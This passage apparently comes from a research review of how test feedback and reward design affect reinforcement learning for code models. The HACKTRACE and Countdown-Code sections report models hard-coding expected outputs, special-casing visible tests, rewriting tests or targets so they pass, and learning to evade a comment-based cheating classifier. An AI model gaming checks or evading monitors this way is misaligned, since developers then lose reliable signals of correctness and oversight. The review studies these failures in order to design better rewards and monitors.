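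Putting the code of all the visible tests in the first prompt raised the success rate on hidden tests by an average of 19.3 points across nine combinations of benchmark and model, although the rate fell in two of them. It also made passing the visible tests a less reliable sign that a program was correct. Of the programs that passed the visible tests, 18.8% failed hidden ones when the model had seen the visible tests in the prompt, compared with 5.6% when it had not. Even so, the number of programs that passed both suites rose from 201 to 316. A developer who wants as many working programs as possible should probably include the visible tests in the prompt, but then trust a pass on them less.

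### Working without visible tests

Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, removed the visible tests. Their method, DryRUN, also never runs the program. The model writes a plan and improves it twice before writing any code. It then makes up an input, traces the program line by line, and revises the plan and the code if it finds a mistake. It does this twice, then checks the code a final time.

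The table compares DryRUN with CodeSIM, which runs the public tests and has the model trace any failure in the same way. Scores are percentages of 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, averaged over three runs.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One program, with example tests in the prompt | 40.8 | 60.4 |
| One program, without examples | 46.3 | 62.9 |
| CodeSIM, with public tests | 64.2 | 74.6 |
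| DryRUN, without public tests | 67.5 | 69.6 |

DryRUN did slightly better than CodeSIM with one model and slightly worse with the other, and it used about 30% fewer tokens. Silva and Perera conclude that public tests matter much less than researchers tend to assume. They also argue that tests cause an "overconfidence gap", because CodeSIM accepts a program as soon as it passes a few easy examples.

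The results for hard problems support this explanation for only one model. GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of them with DryRUN and 41.4% with CodeSIM, but Gemini solved 49.6% with DryRUN and 57.7% with CodeSIM. The two methods also differ in how they plan and when they stop, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tests. A method that combined DryRUN's planning with real test results might beat both.

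The language model that rewrote each problem without its examples also added a description of the input and output formats. This may have made the task clearer, which could also explain the improvement. DryRUN also depends on the model being able to predict what its code will do. When Silva and Perera tried it with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the model couldn't follow the longer prompts and solved none of the hard problems.

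### Learning from feedback that later disappears

When Gehring and colleagues removed the failure messages from RLEF training, the 8B model's final score was about five points lower. A model trained with RLEF is meant to receive such messages while working on a task, whereas Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), Hübotter and colleagues' training method, uses them only to teach the model to write a better program on the first attempt.

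The model acts as a student when it writes a program from the question alone, and as a teacher when it rescores that program's tokens after reading the feedback. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. For a possible token ŷ at position t, the advantage is

A_t(ŷ) = log( π(ŷ | x, f, y_<t) / π(ŷ | x, y_<t) ),

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y_<t is the program up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its advantage is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. If the feedback doesn't change the probability, the advantage is zero.

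In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions then differ from the student's on the part of the program that makes the range include n, and mostly match on the rest.

With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it needed only a quarter as many programs to match GRPO's final score. Both methods seem to have trained on the same 131 problems used for scoring. The comparison is still fair, but the scores don't measure how well either model would do on new problems. Because the visible tests were a random half of the scoring tests, the experiment would be unlikely to reveal much overfitting to the visible ones.

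### Which feedback helped?

Hübotter and colleagues varied the information in the teacher's prompt. Besides the failure message, it could include a correct solution if one of the student's other attempts at the same problem had passed. The "before training" column shows how often the original model solved a problem with this information in its prompt. The "after training" column shows how often the trained student solved it without that information.

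| Information in the teacher's prompt | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure message | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Own correct solution | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Failure message and own correct solution | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed program | 39.3 | 44.5 |

With the failure message alone, SDPO did no better than GRPO, which reached its 41.2% in a somewhat longer run. The gain came from combining the message with correct solutions, probably because the two help on different problems. In the published prompt template, the failure message appears only when none of the student's attempts has passed. GRPO learns nothing from a pass/fail reward on such a problem, but SDPO can still learn from the message.

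Adding the failed program made the results worse. The teacher's new program got the same test output as the failed one 30% of the time when the failed program was included, and 10% of the time when it wasn't. This looks like the anchoring that Verma found at inference.

Correct solutions can also help without any failure messages. On science questions and tool-use tasks that gave only a reward, SDPO used the model's own correct answers as feedback and averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. So part of SDPO's advantage doesn't come from failure detail. The experiment also treated the failure message as a single item. For example, it never removed the expected output while keeping the error type, so it doesn't show how much detail the message needs.

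SDPO also offers a rare comparison between putting feedback in the prompt and training on it. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and allowed 2,750 attempts at each. Independent sampling found a solution in 41.5% of cases. Putting the earlier failure messages in the prompt lowered this to 35.6%, but using them to update the weights after each batch of attempts raised it to 53.2%. Training can accumulate the effects of all the messages, even when there are too many to fit in a prompt. However, the sample is small, and it includes only problems that at least one of the methods had solved.

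SDPO depends on the model being able to work out what a failure message implies. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### A case where feedback gave no lift

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, found no benefit from execution feedback when using SDPO to train a 120-billion-parameter model to speed up GPU kernels. On five tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, an average of 26.3% of kernels were both correct and faster than the reference version when the teacher received the feedback, compared with 30.4% when it didn't.

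Feedback did worse in each of the three paired runs, by 3.2 to 5.0 points, so the result looks fairly consistent for these five tasks, though they are weak evidence about others. The standard deviations, 8.6 and 7.6 points, are larger than the difference between the two versions, but since the gap was similar in every pair, they mostly reflect variation that affected both versions alike.

Barnes suggests that feedback is redundant here because the reward is already informative. A kernel's speed is continuous, so two correct kernels normally get different rewards, and the model can learn from the difference. Failure messages can add more information when the reward is only pass/fail.

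A simpler possibility is that the model had few failures to learn from, because before this experiment it had already trained on other kernels until 98.4% of its output was correct. For a correct kernel, the feedback consisted mainly of its running time and speedup. Those figures don't show how to make the kernel faster, whereas a failed test at least shows a case that the program handles wrongly.

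The version without feedback may also have involved almost no training. According to the paper's token counts, the teacher in that version saw fewer than ten more tokens per kernel than the student did. Two copies of a model with nearly the same prompt will make nearly the same predictions, which leaves the student little to learn. In the one run with a published starting score, the model's score rose from 37.5% to 38.8% without feedback and fell to 35.6% with it. Ordinary GRPO also did badly on these tasks. The result may therefore mainly show that brief training on five tasks didn't work, whatever the teacher saw.

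### Critiques from a stronger model

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, but on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing instead of code. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, and a model about 30 times its size wrote a critique of each answer.

In their version of self-distillation, the learner reads the critique and writes a second answer. Training then teaches it to produce good second answers from the original question alone. The advantage of a second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the learner's first answers. If two of eight first answers are right, the average is 0.25, and a correct second answer has an advantage of 0.75. GRPO would compare the second answers only with each other, so if all eight were correct, each would have an advantage of zero, even though the learner could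 still learn much from them.

Another method trains the learner to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. On a logic puzzle about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, GRPO reached 37.3%, self-distillation 80.2% and critique prediction 88.0%. The differences were much smaller on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where the methods scored 52.6%, 54.8% and 56.7%, respectively, after training on one collection of problems.

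Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a one-sentence verdict on whether the learner's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both the puzzle and the mathematics, so the content of the critique mattered. But the benefit depended on the training method. When the learner practised revising its answers with ordinary multi-turn GRPO, its first answers to the puzzle were about equally good whether it had received critiques or only verdicts.

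This is the strongest evidence that detail in the feedback can improve what a model learns, but it doesn't apply directly to test failures, because a large model can point out the faulty step and explain the right method, while test output shows only what happened when the program ran. The three training studies also differed in other ways.

| | Hübotter and colleagues | Barnes | Song and colleagues |
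|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition programming | Speeding up GPU kernels | Puzzles, mathematics and writing |
| Learner | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Feedback | Test failures and the model's own correct solutions | Correctness, speed and errors, with a correct solution if available | Critique from a larger model |
| Compared with | GRPO, and other kinds of feedback | Self-distillation without feedback | GRPO, and a one-sentence verdict |
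| Effect of feedback | Large when combined with correct solutions | None, or slightly harmful | Large on puzzles, small on mathematics |

Detailed feedback seems to help most when the model often fails, the reward doesn't distinguish between failures, and the message suggests what to change. The kernel experiment met few of these conditions. But the studies used different models and amounts of training, with only 320 kernels per run in Barnes's experiment, so it is unclear from them which condition matters most. A more direct test for coding agents would keep the tasks, model and reward fixed, and train one copy each with a verdict, a failing input, an expected output and a full trace.

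## Should the tests that give feedback also set the reward?

Whoever designs a training environment has to choose which tests count towards the reward, and these can differ from the tests whose results the agent sees. There are three main designs.

- **One visible suite.** The same tests supply the feedback and the reward.
- **Hidden tests in the reward.** The agent gets feedback from visible tests but must also pass hidden ones to earn the full reward, as in RLEF.
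- **Reward only.** The tests set the reward, and the agent gets no feedback from them during the episode.

The evidence favours including hidden tests in the reward. When the same visible tests give the feedback and set the reward, models can learn to pass them without solving the task. Training with a reward but no feedback avoids this and produces equally good first attempts, but the model gains less from feedback later. The evidence is partly indirect because the main experiments with a single visible suite used different models, tasks and prompts from those with hidden tests.

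The median example shows what each design encourages. Suppose a program earns 1 if it passes every test that counts and 0 otherwise. The last column instead shows the reward with partial credit.

| Program | Visible tests count | Visible and hidden tests count | Share of all five tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Special-casing | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sorting | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
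| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If only the visible tests count toward the reward, training does not favor the complete program over the special-casing one. Only the complete program receives a reward if the hidden tests count too. The reward-only design can use the same rewards, but the agent never receives the failure message containing [3, 1, 2] and the answer 2, so it has nothing to copy.

### Training on one visible suite

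In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment that shows how badly a visible test can work as the only reward. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on short Python problems from MBPP, with one test in each prompt. A program earned a reward of 1 for passing that test, minus a small amount for its length. The other tests stayed hidden and didn't affect the reward. The model wrote one program per problem and got no execution feedback.

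Ten runs used this reward. Ten more used the same reward minus a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. After each program, the software added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the conversation, and the probe then estimated the probability that the program was dishonest. The penalty was ten times this probability, so even a 20% estimate produced a penalty larger than the reward for passing the test.

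The table shows the results on 60 evaluation problems after 120 training steps. The averages are calculated from the results of the individual runs.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs classed as hacking | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Runs that solved almost nothing | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Runs classed as honest | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average share of problems where the visible test passed | 68.5% | 50.2% |
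| Average share of problems where all tests passed | 1.2% | 28.5% |

Each of the seven hacking runs without a penalty passed the visible test on 90–100% of problems but passed all the tests on only one of the 60 problems. The same model solved 23–45% of the problems in the seven honest runs with the penalty, so lack of ability can't explain the low score.

The labels are less reliable than the pass rates. Jiang and colleagues classed a run as hacking if the gap between its visible and hidden pass rates exceeded 30 points, without reading the programs. The one "honest" run without a penalty passed the visible test on 8.3% of problems and solved none, so its gap was small only because it did badly on both tests. The deduction for length may also have encouraged hard-coding. When every program for a problem passes, the shortest gets the highest reward, and a program that just returns the expected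 value is usually short.

A larger experiment in the same paper included execution feedback. Qwen3-8B had up to three attempts at each CodeContests problem, and after a failure it received the input, expected output and actual output of the first failed visible test. The reward again depended on passing the visible tests. Without a penalty, a GPT-5.4 judge classified 82–91% of the passing programs as cheating, and only 5–8% of attempts ended in an honest pass. Strong penalties based on the model's internal activity while it wrote the program cut the cheating share to 1–5% and raised honest passes to 27–32% of attempts.

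The penalty must be large enough that cheating earns less than failing honestly. The reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 for a visible pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is 0.5, a cheating program with a monitor score of 0.9 earns 0.55, while an honest failure with a score near zero earns about 0. When λ is 2, the same cheating program earns −0.8. In the experiment, 81% of passing programs still cheated with λ at 0.5, on a set of problems that included some with wrong visible tests.

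Even with strong penalties, only 16–17% of attempts produced an honest program that passed the hidden tests. Another 9–12% produced honest programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The penalty discourages cheating but doesn't reward handling cases that the visible tests miss. Training can also teach a model to evade the monitor. When a simple text classifier supplied the penalty, the cheating programs lost most of their comments, which the classifier had relied on, and the share of passing programs that cheated later rose to 46% in training.

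The larger experiment is a poor guide to how often cheating would develop in ordinary training, because its prompt counted recognising the visible inputs and printing their expected outputs as success. Without that permission, the untrained model's rate of shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%, so training would have had much less cheating to reinforce.

### Why the same reward doesn't always produce cheating

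*Countdown-Code* also rewards a model for passing a test it can see. The task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and target and another with the test, and it can edit both. If the model can't reach a target of 57, it can change the target to 175 or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with this reward. The other six got better at the arithmetic. Cheating became more common when the models first learned from about 15,600 examples by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After training on these examples and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on more than 96% of problems. Removing the cheating examples beforehand kept its cheating rate near zero. A reward that can be earned by cheating therefore seems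 most dangerous when the model already cheats occasionally, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries.

The researchers then tested whether the habit carried over to ordinary programming problems. For each HumanEval problem, they made up to three tests visible and kept the rest hidden. They used this split only for evaluation, not for the training reward. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the visible tests, 4% cheated before any of this training and 41% did afterwards.

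*Countdown-Code* warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones doesn't by itself prove cheating. In one clear case of cheating, a function should return the largest proper divisor of a number. The visible tests use 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment explaining that this makes the test pass. In another case, a program should add up how long a character stays poisoned after several attacks. The code makes a real attempt but miscounts when the effects of two attacks overlap, which no visible test checks.

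This distinction matters for a penalty on cheating, because penalizing every program that does better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones would punish ordinary bugs as dishonesty. A reward that includes the hidden tests doesn't need the distinction, because a cheating program and a buggy one are both wrong and neither should earn the full reward.

### A reward with hidden tests

*ExecCritic* trains its repair agent with feedback from one official fail-to-pass test per issue. The agent's reward also depends on the rest of the official suite, which gives it no feedback.

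| Final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing, invalid or changes the tests | 0 |
| Usable, but fails the feedback test | 0.1 |
| Passes the feedback test, but fails the official suite | 0.2 |
| Passes both after at least one revision | 1.0 |
| Passes both on the first attempt | 1.5 |

The first 0.1 of the reward encourages the agent to submit a usable patch and leave the tests unchanged. Passing the feedback test adds another 0.1, so special-casing that test can earn at most 0.2. To raise the reward from 0.2 to 1.0, the patch must also pass the tests that give the agent no feedback.

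The partial credit still favours an overfitted patch when no attempt succeeds. Training compares eight attempts at the same issue and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. If one overfitted patch earns 0.2 and the other seven attempts earn 0.1, the overfitted patch has an advantage of about 0.09. If one successful patch earns 1.0 and seven overfitted ones earn 0.2, their advantages are 0.7 and −0.1 respectively. *ExecCritic* leaves out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would give the best patch an advantage of about 2.6 in both cases, so that fitting the feedback test would count as much as solving the issue.

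The extra 0.5 for solving the issue on the first attempt discourages the agent from submitting a half-finished patch and waiting for feedback. But it could also favor a policy that solves fewer issues overall. A policy that solves 60% of issues on its first attempt and none later earns an average of 0.9 per issue from its successes, while one that solves 10% on its first attempt and another 70% after feedback earns 0.85.

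The bonus seems to have helped in the experiments. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each version of the repair agent resolved. For every final score, the agent revised its patches using feedback from the same set of generated tests, so the versions differ only in their training.

| Training | First patch | Final patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 64.1 |
| Without the feedback loop | 68.7 | 70.3 |
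| Feedback from an official test, no bonus | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| Feedback from an official test, with bonus | 68.3 | 72.6 |
| Feedback from generated tests, with bonus | 67.6 | 70.9 |

Removing the bonus lowered the first-patch score by 1.9 points and the final score by 1.2. These are averages over three repair runs, and 1.2 points is only six issues out of 500, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

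Using generated tests for feedback in training lowered the final score from 72.6% to 70.9%. One likely reason is that the reward checks the feedback test before the official suite, so a patch that fails the feedback test earns 0.1 even if it passes the whole suite. This shouldn't happen when the feedback test comes from that suite, but a correct patch can fail a generated test that is wrong. It then earns 0.1, less than the 0.2 earned by an incorrect patch that passes the wrong test.

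When a test is wrong, an agent that distrusts it and submits its patch anyway gets a lower reward than one that breaks its patch to pass the test. Checking the official suite first would fix this. But wrong tests also produce misleading failure messages, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 1.7-point loss came from the messages and how much from the reward.

Hidden tests can be wrong too, and a working patch that fails one loses most of its reward with no message explaining why.

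### Reward without feedback

The version of *ExecCritic* trained without the feedback loop is the closest of these to a reward-only design. Its first patches were as good as the full version's (68.7% against 68.3%), and its final score was 6.2 points above the untrained agent's, compared with 8.5 points for the full version. Training without practice in using feedback therefore produced most of the improvement, much as in the multi-turn training experiments on competition problems. But the agent trained without the loop gained only 1.6 points from revising its patches, while the full version gained 4.3.

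In a reward-only design, the reward is the agent's only information about failed programs, so the design depends heavily on how the reward scores them. Partial credit seems like an obvious way to distinguish them. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it by training three models to write programs in a single attempt, with a reward that was either all-or-nothing or the share of tests passed.

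Partial credit gave no reliable gain. In the four comparisons, it changed the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points. The chance that at least one of 16 programs was correct fell by about two points in every comparison. With one model, partial credit sped up early learning, but the all-or-nothing reward later reached the same performance.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the pass rate being a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. A program may pass most tests because it uses brute force or was fitted to the suite, and one small mistake may make a nearly correct program fail most of them. In the median example, partial credit ranks the sorting program above the special-casing one, but it also ranks the special-casing program above the original, even though special-casing brings the program no closer to a solution.

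Fu and colleagues found a clear benefit from a graded reward that counts only the tests passed before the first failure, so the result doesn't rule out every kind of partial credit.

### Ending the episode on a visible pass

When the same visible tests give feedback and set the reward, a program that passes them has already earned the full reward, so checking it further can't raise its score. Further checking could raise the score when the reward includes hidden tests, but *ExecCritic*, like RLEF, ends the episode as soon as the patch passes the feedback test, so the agent can't check further.

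Suppose an issue requires changes in two places and the feedback test covers only one of them. If the agent fixes that place and asks for a check, the episode ends with a reward of 0.2 before it can find the other. This gives the agent a reason to examine the whole issue before asking, and it usually has time, with up to 200 turns for its first patch and 40 for each revision. But a failure message directs its attention to one fault, and if it asks for a check after fixing that fault, the episode can end while others remain.

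The Sphinx repair shows a milder problem. The final patch was correct but still contained the agent's earlier edit to the wrong parser, because the run ended when the tests passed, before the agent could remove it.

Stopping at the first pass also prevents an agent from spoiling a patch that has passed. In Yang and colleagues' runs, edits made after a first pass helped Qwen3.6-27B but harmed DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *ExecCritic* doesn't test a version that allows more work after a pass, so its results can't show whether its repair agent would have finished incomplete patches or damaged correct ones with more turns.
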